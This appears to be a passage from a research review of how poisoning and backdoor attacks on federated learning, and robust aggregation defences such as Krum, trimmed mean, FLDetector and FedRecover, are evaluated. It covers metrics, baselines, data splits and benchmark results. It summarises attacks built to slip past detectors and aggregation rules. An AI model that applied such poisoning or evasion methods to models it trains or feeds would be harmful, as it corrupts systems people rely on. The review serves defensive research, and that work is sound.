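How much an attacker gains from knowing the aggregation rule and the honest updates varies by defence. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that averages the n − f updates closest together, after clients have applied momentum. With 20% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, their backdoor worked on 99% of triggered inputs when the attacker knew both and 45% when the attacker knew neither. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 81% and 80%.

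Many experiments also help the defender by telling the server the exact number of malicious clients, f. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the need for this number among the weaknesses of existing detection methods. If a defence fails even when given f, the result is hard to dismiss, but a success supports the defence only for servers that can estimate f well. A fair test would repeat the experiment with f set too low and too high. The same applies to a clipping threshold chosen after seeing the results.

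The most convincing evidence against a defence is an attack that succeeds when the attacker is poorly informed and the server is well-informed. Yang and colleagues' backdoor attack on FLDetector comes close, since the attacker knew neither the rule nor the honest updates. A defence has the strongest support when it withstands an attack designed for it, with a fully informed attacker and a server that has to guess f.

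A fair test should still hide some information from the attacker. After breaking centered clipping, Özfatura and colleagues proposed a version that splits the clients into groups and clips each group around a reference point that depends on the groups before it. This makes it hard for the attacker to predict which reference point will apply to a malicious update. In an adaptive attack on this defence, the attacker should know how the server forms the groups, but not the random choices it makes in a particular round.

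## How the damage is measured

Suppose an attack raises a model's error rate from 3% to 17%. One paper may report an increase of 14 percentage points and another an increase of 467%, and both are right. Papers also differ in which undamaged model they use as a baseline, which training round's model they test and how they combine the results of several attacks. Any of these choices can reverse a ranking of attacks or defences, even if the experiments are identical.

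### Accuracy, points and percentages

The basic measurement is test accuracy under attack, the share of held-out examples that the global model classifies correctly:

A* = correct predictions / test examples,  E* = 1 − A*

Here E* is the error rate under attack. These numbers measure the accuracy of the model users would get, but they don't separate the attack's effect from other limits on accuracy, such as a small network or a hard dataset.

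Attack impact isolates the change by subtracting. If A is the accuracy without an attack, then

I = A − A*

in percentage points. Both Shejwalkar and Houmansadr and Shejwalkar and colleagues use this definition. It hides how much accuracy there was to lose. Krum reached only 53.5% on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, so a loss of 43.6 points took it all the way down to random guessing. The trimmed mean lost 45.8 points, which looks worse, but it started from 67.7% and still classified 21.9% of the images correctly.

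The relative increase in error divides by the starting error E:

(E* − E) / E

Fang and colleagues often describe their results this way. Two of their partial-knowledge results show how much the choice matters:

| | Krum, Breast Cancer | Trimmed mean, CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Error under attack | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Attack impact | 14 points | 52 points |
| Relative increase in error | 467% | 306% |
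| Relative loss of accuracy | 14% | 63% |

The attack on Krum raises error by 14 percentage points and the attack on the trimmed mean raises it by 52, almost four times as much. The attack on Krum is worse by relative increase in error, which divides those points by the starting error. Dividing them by the starting accuracy instead makes the attack on the trimmed mean worse again.

The relative increase can be useful, since a hospital might well care that a diagnostic model now makes nearly six times as many mistakes. But it is unreliable when the starting error is small. An error of 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035 before rounding, and rounding alone allows a relative increase between 371% and 600%, while the impact stays between 13 and 15 percentage points. The Breast Cancer test set is also so small that an error rate of 0.03 means only three or four mistakes per run.

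Papers also use the percent sign for different measures. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write "45.6%" for a loss of 45.6 percentage points, whereas the percentages in *A Little Is Enough* are relative losses.

Ratios between two attacks' impacts are even less reliable. Against the median on Purchase, the attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed for that defence reduced accuracy by 11.0 points, and the directed deviation attack reduced it by 0.2. The ratio is 55, but the 0.2 is an average of three runs and could easily be noise. For the trimmed mean on MNIST, they give the directed deviation attack's impact as 1.8 points in their table and 1.2 in their text, so their own attack's 11.0 points is either six or nine times as much. They also say their rule-agnostic attacks had 60 times the impact of earlier ones against Krum on Purchase. But A Little Is Enough, the rule-agnostic attack they compare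 with, raised Krum's accuracy there, so the ratio from their table would be negative.

### What counts as the undamaged model

Attack impact normally compares a defence under attack with the same defence when nobody attacks. This leaves out the accuracy that the server gave up by using the defence at all. Comparing with plain averaging without an attack includes it. For a defence D,

A_avg − A*_D = (A_avg − A_D) + (A_D − A*_D)

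The left side is the total loss. On the right, the first bracket is the loss caused by the defence and the second is the attack impact.

On CH-MNIST, plain averaging had an error rate of 0.09 without an attack. The results of Fang and colleagues under the partial-knowledge attack then split up as follows, in percentage points:

| Rule | Cost of the defence | Attack impact | Total loss | Error under attack |
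|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 20 | 44 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Trimmed mean | 8 | 52 | 60 | 0.69 |
| Median | 8 | 40 | 48 | 0.57 |

Krum produces a worse model than the trimmed mean, although it looks more robust when judged by attack impact. This is because Krum had already lost 20 points before the attack began.

The Purchase dataset gives a more extreme example. Without an attack, Krum reached 62.1% accuracy and Multi-Krum 91.9%. The impact of A Little Is Enough, measured as the drop in accuracy, was −15.8 points for Krum and 1.5 for Multi-Krum, so the attack appears to have improved Krum. Krum was still less accurate than Multi-Krum under attack, at 77.9% compared with 90.4%.

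Defences can themselves reduce accuracy, some far more than others. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules without any attack on non-IID CIFAR-10 data divided among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. A server that switched from averaging to Krum in this setting would lose 39.7 percentage points of accuracy even if it was never attacked.

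The total loss doesn't show whether the attack or the defence caused the harm, which someone trying to improve a defence needs to know. Reporting the three accuracies A_avg, A_D and A*_D lets readers calculate how much harm each caused.

"Without an attack" can mean either that the f malicious clients take part honestly or that they are absent. The choice hardly matters with IID data, but when clients' data differ greatly, removing a fifth of the clients can remove most examples of some class, and no defence can recover what those clients never sent. *ProDiGy* defines the server's goal under attack as the lowest loss on the honest clients' data alone, so the natural reference for that goal is a run without the malicious clients.

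The operator of a real system sees only A* and has none of these baselines to compare it with. In an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, a provider whose FEMNIST model could reach 85% accuracy gets between 78% and 82% under attack and assumes this is the best it can achieve.

### The last model or the best one

Every round produces a global model, and a paper can test the last one or the best one. Fang and colleagues did both for a neural network on MNIST. Each cell gives the error rate without an attack, with partial knowledge and with full knowledge:

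| Rule | Last model | Best saved model |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.11 / 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.69 / 0.70 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 / 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Median | 0.06 / 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.06 / 0.11 / 0.32 |

For the median, saving the best model instead of the last cuts the impact of the partial-knowledge attack from 22 points to 5, so the model must have been fairly good at some point and deteriorated later. The median looks much worse than the trimmed mean when the last model is measured, but slightly better when the best one is. When the attacker has full knowledge, saving the best model doesn't help the median at all, so no round produced a good model. Label flipping raised the median's error to 0.16 in the last model but had no effect on the best one.

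The relative metric is misleading for Krum too. Saving the best model reduces the damage from 64 percentage points to 59, but the relative increase in error rises from 582% to 590% because the starting error falls from 0.11 to 0.10.

Fang and colleagues picked the best model by its error on the test set, and they note that this favours the server. A real server would need clean data to make this choice, and most robust aggregation rules are meant for servers that have none. Testing the best model is therefore fair for a defence like FLTrust, which already assumes clean data, but it gives Krum or the median an unrealistic advantage. It also overstates accuracy when training is unstable. If accuracy swings between 30% and 70% from round to round, the best model scores 70%, even if the server would have deployed a worse one.

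Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define attack impact using the best model over all rounds, as do Shejwalkar and colleagues, whereas the main results of Fang and colleagues use the final model. This difference may partly explain why the directed deviation attack did large damage in its original experiments but caused small losses in those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

### The mean over attacks or the worst attack

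A defence tested against several attacks gets several results, and papers often condense them into one number. The mean and the worst case can disagree completely. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet against five attacks that could see the honest updates. One of the defences was adaptive federated averaging (AFA), which discards updates whose direction differs unusually from the weighted average. Three of the seven compare as follows:

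| Defence | Mean loss, points | Worst loss, points | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 21.7 | 47.0 | 19.8% |
| Krum | 24.6 | 43.6 | 9.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 25.7 | 36.8 | 30.8% |

AFA has the smallest mean loss of the seven defences, but in the worst case only one defence loses more points. Two of the five attacks barely affected AFA, which lowered its mean loss. An attacker who knew about AFA would use the attack that works instead.

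The mean damage depends on which attacks a paper happens to include. Adding five attacks that do nothing would halve every mean in the table and leave the worst cases unchanged. A mean makes sense if the attacks represent accidents that occur with known frequencies. Against someone who chooses the attack, the worst case is the relevant number, and *ProDiGy* uses it to compare defences in the settings where the competing defences still work. Zhang and colleagues instead average over attacks in their benchmark.

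The worst case is the maximum of several noisy measurements, so it tends to overstate the damage when each measurement averages only a few runs. It can also understate the damage, because it covers only the attacks tested. For example, an attack designed against DnC raised DnC's worst loss on CIFAR-10 from 4.3 points to 6.1.

A worst-case comparison also depends on which defences it includes. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that DnC cuts the maximum loss from 36.8 points to 6.1 on CIFAR-10, from 11.6 to 1.8 on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 baseline is Multi-Krum, the existing rule with the smallest worst-case loss on that dataset. The baseline for Purchase and MNIST is the median, although AFA lost at most 3.4 points on Purchase and 2.5 on MNIST. DnC's advantage over AFA is only 1.6 points on Purchase and 0.6 on MNIST.

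### Success rates for targeted attacks

A backdoor can leave test accuracy unchanged, so backdoor papers report the attack success rate:

ASR = triggered inputs classified as the attacker's label / triggered test inputs

The test should exclude inputs whose correct label is the attacker's label, since a clean model that classifies them correctly would count as successfully attacked. A model that gives every input the attacker's label has a success rate of 100% even if it contains no backdoor, and a ten-class model that guesses at random scores about 10%. The success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

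Zhang and colleagues combine the two into single scores. Targeted attack impact (TAI) measures an attack, and targeted defence robustness (TDR) measures a defence:

TAI = A*/A + ASR

TDR = A*/A + 1 − ASR

Higher accuracy raises both TAI and TDR. The defender wants an accurate model, and so does a targeted attacker, because nobody deploys an inaccurate one. An attack with no effect has a TAI of about 1, and an ideal backdoor has a TAI of 2. The best possible TDR is also 2, though small accidental gains in accuracy can push it slightly higher.

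Because TAI adds its parts together, it hides which of them changed. On non-IID MNIST data with several local steps per round, accuracy without an attack was 91.4%, averaged over the defences. Under model replacement, in which the attacker scales up a backdoored update so that it takes over the global model, accuracy averaged 53.2% and the attack's success rate 64.5%. Under targeted label flipping, accuracy averaged 89.2% and the success rate 20.6%. TAI calculated from these averages is 1.23 for model replacement and 1.18 for label flipping, although model replacement lowered accuracy by 38.2 percentage points and label flipping mostly failed.

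TDR has the same problem at the bottom of its scale. If the baseline is an almost perfect ten-class model, an attack that leaves its accuracy intact and succeeds on every trigger gives a TDR of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A defence that itself reduces the model to random guessing gives about 0.1 + 1 − 0.1, which is also 1. An operator would treat these two failures very differently, because only the second lowers the model's accuracy and is therefore easy to notice.

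### Errors in detecting clients

Defences that remove clients can report how often they remove the wrong ones:

false negative rate = malicious clients kept / f

false positive rate = honest clients removed / (n − f)

The false negative rate is a share of the malicious clients and the false positive rate is a share of the honest ones, which makes a false positive rate easy to underestimate. In one test by Khan and colleagues, using CIFAR-10, FedSGD and 5 malicious clients out of 100, FLDetector had a false negative rate of 0 and a false positive rate of 21%. It caught all five attackers but also removed about 20 of the 95 honest clients, so about four in five of the clients it removed were honest.

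A more informative quantity is the share of malicious clients among those that remain:

f · FNR / ( f · FNR + (n − f)(1 − FPR) )

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. On Fashion-MNIST, again with 5 malicious clients and FedSGD, FNR was 40% and FPR 52%. FLDetector removed three of the five attackers and about half of the honest clients. The malicious share fell only from 5% to about 4.2%, which hardly seems worth half the training data.

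Even that share doesn't determine the damage, because a client that evades detection may do little harm, and the damage also depends on what happens after detection. When Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover with both error rates at 30%, increasing the number of warm-up rounds, in which clients send exact updates, from 10 to 20 raised the repaired model's accuracy from 67% to 70%. Detection rates also have no obvious meaning for the median or norm clipping, which never declare a client malicious, so comparing these defences with a detector requires measuring accuracy.

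### Which clients and classes lose accuracy

Global accuracy is an average over test examples. If client k has tₖ test examples and the model classifies a share aₖ of them correctly, then

A = Σₖ tₖaₖ / Σₖ tₖ

The average gives more weight to clients with more data, and a good average can hide clients for whom the model is nearly useless. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that only two reported results per client.

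In a test of the trimmed mean on FEMNIST with 300 clients, 60 of them malicious, the directed deviation attack lowered global accuracy from 82% to 66%. Without the attack, individual clients' accuracies clustered around the global figure but varied a lot. Under attack, most clients fell below 66%, so a typical user of the poisoned model did worse than the global accuracy suggests. This can happen if a minority of clients with more data or much higher accuracy raises the average.

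Repairing the model with FedRecover raised global accuracy to 74%. When Khan and colleagues set both detection error rates to 50%, every client's accuracy after the repair was below 66% and lower than the poisoned model's global accuracy.

Classes can differ as much as clients do. The same authors trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, first on the standard balanced data and then after removing 90% of the training images from every class except class 0. They compared overall accuracy with mean per-class accuracy, which gives each of the C classes equal weight:

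A_class = (1/C) Σ_c (correct predictions in class c / test examples in class c)

| Data and measure | No attack | Under attack | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, either measure | 70.8% | 42.7% | 28.2 | 40% |
| Imbalanced, overall | 68% | 48% | 20 | 29% |
| Imbalanced, mean per class | 52% | 27% | 25 | 48% |
| Class 0, balanced | 75.8% | 17.3% | 58.5 | 77% |
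| Class 0, imbalanced | 86.2% | 64.3% | 21.9 | 25% |

When accuracy is averaged over classes, the attack removes almost half of the imbalanced model's accuracy, a larger share than the balanced model loses. The imbalanced model looks more robust when measured by overall accuracy, which falls by 20 points instead of 28. This is mostly because class 0 supplies over half of the imbalanced training data and is much less affected by the attack than it is when the data is balanced.

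The two averages can differ only if the test set is imbalanced too. If it has the same proportions as the training data, always answering "class 0" would give an overall accuracy of 53%, better than the poisoned model's 48%, but a mean per-class accuracy of 10%. With those proportions, the overall accuracy calculated from the per-class figures under attack is also nearer 45% than 48%, so the exact size of the effect is a little uncertain, though its direction is clear.

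### What a result must state

To compare a result with one from another paper, a reader needs:

- the raw accuracy with and without the attack, from which they can calculate points or percentages themselves
- the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack in the same setup, and whether the f malicious clients took part honestly in the baseline runs
- whether the tested model is the last or the best, and what data the server used to choose it
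- a separate result for each attack, with the worst one identified
- for a backdoor, the success rate and the ordinary accuracy as two numbers
- for a detector, both error rates together with n and f
- the number of runs and the spread between them
- the size and class balance of the test set and, when clients or classes are uneven, the accuracy of the worst-served ones

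## How the experimental setup changes the result

Two experiments can use the same attack, defence and metric and still produce different results. With 20% malicious clients, the directed deviation attack reduced a trimmed mean model's accuracy on MNIST by 2 points in one experiment by Khan and colleagues and by 12 points in another. The experiments differed mainly in how the honest clients trained. The dataset and how the experimenter divides it among clients can affect the result even more.

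### What 50 defence papers tested

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, classified the experiments in 50 papers on defences. Khan and colleagues extended the analysis in 2025. They warn that common choices create a false sense of security, but not all of these choices favour the defence:

| Choice | Share of papers, as reported | Which side it tends to favour |
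|---|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST | About 30% | Defence |
| IID data | About 50% | Defence |
| Only simple attacks | About 40% | Defence |
| FedSGD instead of FedAvg | About 40% | Attack |
| No cross-device setting | 76% | Attack, because the same malicious clients can act in every round |

The 2023 paper also lists the datasets, attacks, data split and training algorithm of each of the 50 papers, so readers can check most of these figures. In that list, 22 papers use IID data and 20 use only FedSGD, which is close to the reported shares.

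The 2025 version says that about 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but the list contains just seven such papers, or 14%. The 2023 text makes a weaker claim, that 30% of the papers draw most of their conclusions from MNIST. This is probably a percentage of the 35 papers that use MNIST at all, since the seven papers and three others that the text names would be 29% of those 35.

The share of papers that tested only simple attacks depends on whether backdoors count as simple. Fourteen papers tested only random noise, flipped labels, reversed signs and similar attacks. Six more added a backdoor but no stronger untargeted attack, and including them brings the total to 40%. The papers that introduced Krum and analysed the trimmed mean are on this list, but both appeared before the stronger attacks existed.

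Papers often combine a setup choice that favours the attack with one that favours the defence. Of the 20 papers that use only FedSGD, 16 use IID data. In those 16, the slow training makes attacks more effective but the similarity of the clients' data makes them less so, and the overall bias is hard to predict without repeating the experiments.

### The dataset

Khan and colleagues ran the directed deviation attack against the trimmed mean on several datasets, using FedAvg and 20% malicious clients:

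| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Relative increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2 | 154% |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% | 17 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% | 32 | 178% |

Elsewhere they report an accuracy loss of under 1% on MNIST, and the 2025 version describes the declines as "peaking at 50% for CIFAR10". The 50% appears to be the remaining accuracy, because the loss is 32 points, or 39% of the original accuracy.

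They call MNIST intrinsically robust and attribute the differences to the complexity of the tasks. This is plausibly because many quite different models can recognise nearly all of the digits, so an attacker can shift the model's parameters some way before many predictions change. On CIFAR-10, more images lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a shift of the same relative size changes more predictions.

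However, the attack does affect the MNIST model, which makes about two and a half times as many mistakes as before, a larger relative increase than on FEMNIST. The model also no longer appears robust when clients train with FedSGD. In the same authors' FedSGD experiments, its accuracy was 92% without the malicious clients and 80% under attack.

A dataset on which every defence does well is also a poor basis for choosing between them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, tested a new defence that clusters the updates around those of a few clients the server knows to be honest. With up to 10% malicious clients using A Little Is Enough, accuracy in percent was:

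| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4 | 97.4 | 82.0 | 37.1 |
| Krum | 95.3 | 96.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Median | 97.1 | 96.0 | 62.1 | 31.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 98.6 | 97.5 | 81.2 | 36.2 |
| FLTrust | 98.1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 56.5 |
| EnCAgg | 98.6 | 98.2 | 81.6 | 81.0 |

On MNIST, all six rules end within about two points of each other, and Krum looks slightly worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10, Krum beats the plain average by 36 points and is one of the two rules in the table that withstand this attack. Someone who tested only on MNIST would have rejected Krum.

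The two columns differ in model and training length as well as in images. The MNIST model was a small convolutional network trained for 500 rounds, and the CIFAR-10 model was a ResNet-18 trained for 5,000. A small push in a constant direction therefore had ten times as many rounds to accumulate on CIFAR-10. The step size is also uncertain. For two malicious clients out of 20, the original formula for A Little Is Enough gives z = 0, which means no attack, so these experiments must have used a larger step.

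### The split of the data

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each come as a single dataset, so experimenters have to divide them among simulated clients. Apart from an IID split, the two most common methods are Fang and colleagues' method and one based on the Dirichlet distribution.

The Fang split, as in the 2020 experiments, sends each example to the group of clients for its label with a fixed probability. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, call this probability q and give the rest of the rule. With L classes, each other group receives the example with probability

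(1 − q)/(L − 1)

The examples in each group are then divided evenly among its clients. With 100 clients and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, q = 0.9 gives each client about 450 images of one class and five or six of each other class. The other nine clients in its group have the same mixture, so the data are non-IID between groups but IID within them.

The Dirichlet split treats every client separately. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe it as follows. For each class k, the experimenter draws a set of shares that add up to 1,

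(pₖ₁, …, pₖₙ) ~ Dir(α)

and gives client j the share pₖⱼ of that class. A smaller α makes the shares more unequal. If 100 clients divide the 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class, each receives 50 on average. The standard deviation is about 70 images for α = 0.5 and 150 for α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, more than half of the clients get practically no images of a given class, while a few get hundreds. The clients' total amounts of data also vary widely, whereas the Fang split gives everyone about the same amount.

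Khan and colleagues compared both splits with real federated datasets and found the Dirichlet split more realistic, because real clients also differ in how much data they have and which classes they hold. They then tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg:

| Split | No attack | Directed deviation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, q = 0.1 (IID) | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Fang, q = 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 |
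| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

With α = 0.1, the later attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr lowered accuracy further, to 51%.

The shift an attacker can cause in the trimmed mean is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the honest values. A data split across clients that doubles σ therefore doubles the shift, even if the average honest update gets no larger. The min-max attack benefits in the same way.

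Accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to how much damage the attack will do. Before the attack, the model is slightly more accurate with α = 0.1 than with q = 0.9, but it loses three times as many points once the attack begins. An experimenter who judged the difficulty of a split by clean accuracy would wrongly pick q = 0.9 as the harder test.

The two parameters have no common scale, however, and the experimenters chose to pair q = 0.9 with α = 0.1. In FedSGD experiments by Khan and colleagues on the same dataset, the attack did more damage with q = 0.7 (24 points) than with α = 0.3 (11 points). So the results don't show that every Dirichlet split is harder than every Fang split.

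Differences between clients' data also weakened defences in other experiments. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) mixed six attacks among 25 clients, and every rule became less accurate as the clients' data grew more different. In *ProDiGy*, with three malicious clients out of ten and strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the worst attack often reduced the accuracy of the competing robust rules to about 10%, the same as random guessing.

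A paper that describes its clients' data only as "non-IID" omits much of what determines its result. In its review of defences, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) had to use the term for everything from mild to extreme splits, because some papers do not report how much the data differed between clients.

### The training algorithm

The original FedRecover experiments used FedSGD on MNIST for 2,000 rounds, and the directed deviation attack lowered the accuracy of the trimmed mean from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues switched to FedAvg and tuned its settings. The model reached 98.7% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered that only to 96.7%. On all four datasets they tried, accuracy under attack was at least as high with FedAvg as with FedSGD, and FedAvg needed 5 to 20% as much communication.

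They attribute this to the number of training rounds. The attacker can influence the model once per round, so it has far fewer chances to do so in 50 rounds than in 2,000. This explanation fits attacks that push the model in the same direction every round, because their effect accumulates.

But time can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker present in every round influences the same share of the training in a short run as in a long one. The size of each malicious push relative to the honest progress in that round also matters. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a FedAvg client took roughly 62 local steps per round. As in the argument about min-max and local training, these steps increase the length of the average honest update more than they increase its noise, so a push small enough to pass as noise cancels less of the progress. This protection is weaker when clients' data differ.

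Continuing to train after the model has converged could distinguish the two explanations. Accuracy should keep falling as the attack continues if FedAvg helps only because training finishes early, but should level off if FedAvg helps by making honest clients' updates more similar.

The comparison is also uneven, because Khan and colleagues tuned FedAvg but set up FedSGD to match the accuracy in earlier papers. In their other experiments, on Fashion-MNIST, FedSGD reached 75.2% accuracy in 2,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.003, but about 85% in 500 rounds with a rate of 0.1. Much of the older baselines' slowness may therefore come from the learning rate rather than from FedSGD itself.

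The faster FedSGD still lost 24 points on the Fang split with q = 0.7, while FedAvg lost 9 with q = 0.9, where the clients differ more. This suggests that local training gives some protection beyond what faster convergence provides.

An evaluation that uses only slow FedSGD makes the attack look more dangerous than it would be in a normal FedAvg system. It can also make a new defence look more necessary, since there is more damage to prevent.

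### FedRecover under other conditions

To repair a poisoned model, FedRecover repeats the training without the detected clients, but saves communication by estimating most of the honest clients' updates from stored ones. The server requests exact updates only in the first T_w rounds, then in every T_c-th round, and in the last T_f rounds. It also requests them when an estimate looks abnormal. Training for T rounds therefore needs exact updates in at least

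T_w + (T − T_w − T_f)/T_c + T_f

rounds.

Khan and colleagues could not get the original FedRecover code, so they wrote their own version. On the datasets from the original paper, it worked about as well as reported. It raised accuracy from 80% to 91% on MNIST and from 64% to 72.7% on Fashion-MNIST, while full retraining without the malicious clients reached 92% and 75.2%. The gap to full retraining was larger on harder datasets, at 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. Some of this loss comes from FedRecover's estimates of client updates alone. Even with no attack at any stage, FedRecover lowered accuracy by 3 points on FEMNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10.

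These tests assume perfect detection. If the detector misses 10% of the malicious clients and wrongly removes 10% of the honest ones, the repaired FEMNIST model reaches 74% accuracy, compared with 82% for retraining with honest clients only. The adaptive attack on FLDetector produced detection error rates far above 10%.

Training with FedAvg instead of FedSGD removes much of the reason to use FedRecover. In the 2,000-round MNIST test, FedRecover needed exact client updates in the first 20 rounds, the last 10 and every tenth round in between. That makes at least 227 rounds, which saves at most about 89% of the communication needed to retrain with FedSGD. However, FedAvg can train a better model from scratch in 50 rounds. On FEMNIST, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy with roughly 40 rounds of exact updates, while ordinary retraining reached about 80% with the same number. FedRecover also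 has to store every client's past updates, which Khan and colleagues estimated would take about 200 GB for 1,000 rounds on MNIST.

They also varied the data split, using Fashion-MNIST and FedSGD. Accuracy in percent was:

| Split | Retrained from scratch | Poisoned | Repaired | Shortfall from retraining | Gain over poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, q = 0.3 | 85.2 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 7.0 | −0.4 |
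| Fang, q = 0.7 | 85.2 | 61.1 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| Fang, q = 1.0 | 84.6 | 35.8 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 11.1 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.7 | 84.7 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 8.2 | −0.8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.3 | 85.0 | 73.7 | 71.7 | 13.3 | −2.0 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that FedRecover works well when clients are similar and poorly when they differ. The gap between the repaired model and a retrained one supports this, but the gain over the poisoned model does not. In the three settings where the attack did the least damage, the repaired model was slightly worse than the poisoned one. FedRecover helped only where the attack had lowered performance by more than 20 points, and even there the repaired model fell well short of a retrained one.

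### How far the survey's conclusions carry

The survey counts how many papers made each choice but doesn't rerun their experiments, so it doesn't show how many of the 50 defences would fail a harder test. Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. These are not independent examples, because FedRecover uses the trimmed mean to combine updates. None of the three needs clean data on the server, so the results are weak evidence about defences that do, such as FLTrust.

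All but one of the new experiments use image classification. The exception is a language experiment with data from Stack Overflow. The paper lists other kinds of data, such as sensor readings and combinations of images and text, as untested.

The attacker's knowledge is also unclear. In the 2023 paper, the attacker has only the malicious clients' data, while in the 2025 version it has full knowledge unless stated otherwise, yet some of the same results appear in both. This matters little for comparisons within one table, but it makes the absolute losses harder to compare with those in other papers.

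Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who co-wrote the survey, also designed one of the strong attacks that they fault other papers for leaving out. Only three of the 50 papers used it. Its results against many defences justify including it, but a fair count should cover only papers written after the attack was published in 2021.

### Papers from 2026

Newer papers have dropped some of these habits and kept others. Three examples show the range:

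| Paper | Datasets | Clients | Local training | Attacks by others that it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TinyGuard* | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 50 | FedAvg | Sign flipping, scaled gradients |
| Xiao and colleagues | EMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 40, of which 10 take part per round | Five steps | Noise, sign flipping, label flipping, min-max, min-sum |
| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10, news recommendations | 20 or 50 | One batch per round | A Little Is Enough, min-max, an attack on news recommendation |

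*TinyGuard* comes closest to the pattern the survey criticises. It uses two easy datasets and simple attacks, although it also uses a Dirichlet split and adds its own adaptive attack. Xiao and colleagues avoid most of these problems by using harder datasets, local training and Dirichlet splits with α = 0.1 and 0.5. Their results show why the choice of attack matters. Two defences based on the geometric median could come close to the new defence under the simple attacks, but neither could train a useful model under min-max and min-sum.

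The *EnCAgg* experiments combine strong attacks with FedSGD-style training. They include an adaptive attack by someone who knows the defence, but apparently only on MNIST, since the reported accuracies are higher than any the paper achieved on CIFAR-10. With 10% malicious clients, accuracy was 97.5% with EnCAgg and 95.5% with plain averaging, so it stayed high even without a defence. The result with 60% malicious clients is more informative, because EnCAgg kept 94.7% accuracy while plain averaging fell to 73.1%.

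The choice of attacks has improved in other papers too. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tests six attacks, including min-max, min-sum and PoisonedFL, on three datasets. Krum worked against PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10 but failed against min-max and min-sum on Fashion-MNIST. Two papers that each tested only one of these setups would have reached opposite conclusions about Krum.

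The small number of clients has changed least, and none of the three papers in the table uses more than 50. Several recent papers also test a majority of malicious clients. For example, Xiao and colleagues and *EnCAgg* test 60%, and *StratFL* (2026), which uses MNIST and CIFAR-10, tests up to 70%. The median, Krum and the geometric median need an honest majority, so their guarantees don't apply in these tests, and their failure there is little evidence of how they compare at 10 or 20%. FLTrust is a fairer comparison at these shares, as it also has information beyond the clients' updates. On CIFAR-10, with 60% of clients malicious and using the A Little Is Enough attack, FLTrust reached 20% accuracy and EnCAgg reached 81%.

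## What large benchmarks find

Papers test attacks and defences under different conditions, and a benchmark removes some of those differences by running everything in one code base. FLPoison, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SoK* in 2025, covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for 2,040 combinations in all. Eight of the attacks are untargeted model poisoning, and the other seven try to cause particular misclassifications, mostly through backdoors.

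The experiments train LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All clients take part in every round, using either FedSGD or FedOpt. Zhang and colleagues set FedOpt's server learning rate to 1, which makes FedOpt equivalent to FedAvg with equally weighted clients. The data are IID or follow a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5.

The two datasets also seem to differ in their share of malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues list 24 malicious clients out of 50 and 4 out of 20, and their additional experiments suggest that the first setting is for MNIST and the second for CIFAR-10. With 24 out of 50, Krum just misses the condition for its guarantee, 2f + 2 < n, and Bulyan would need 99 clients for its own guarantee, so failures of these two rules on MNIST are unsurprising.

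### Which attacks rank highest

Averaged over the defences, both training algorithms and both data splits, accuracy in percent was:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Directed deviation | 60.9 | 50.5 |
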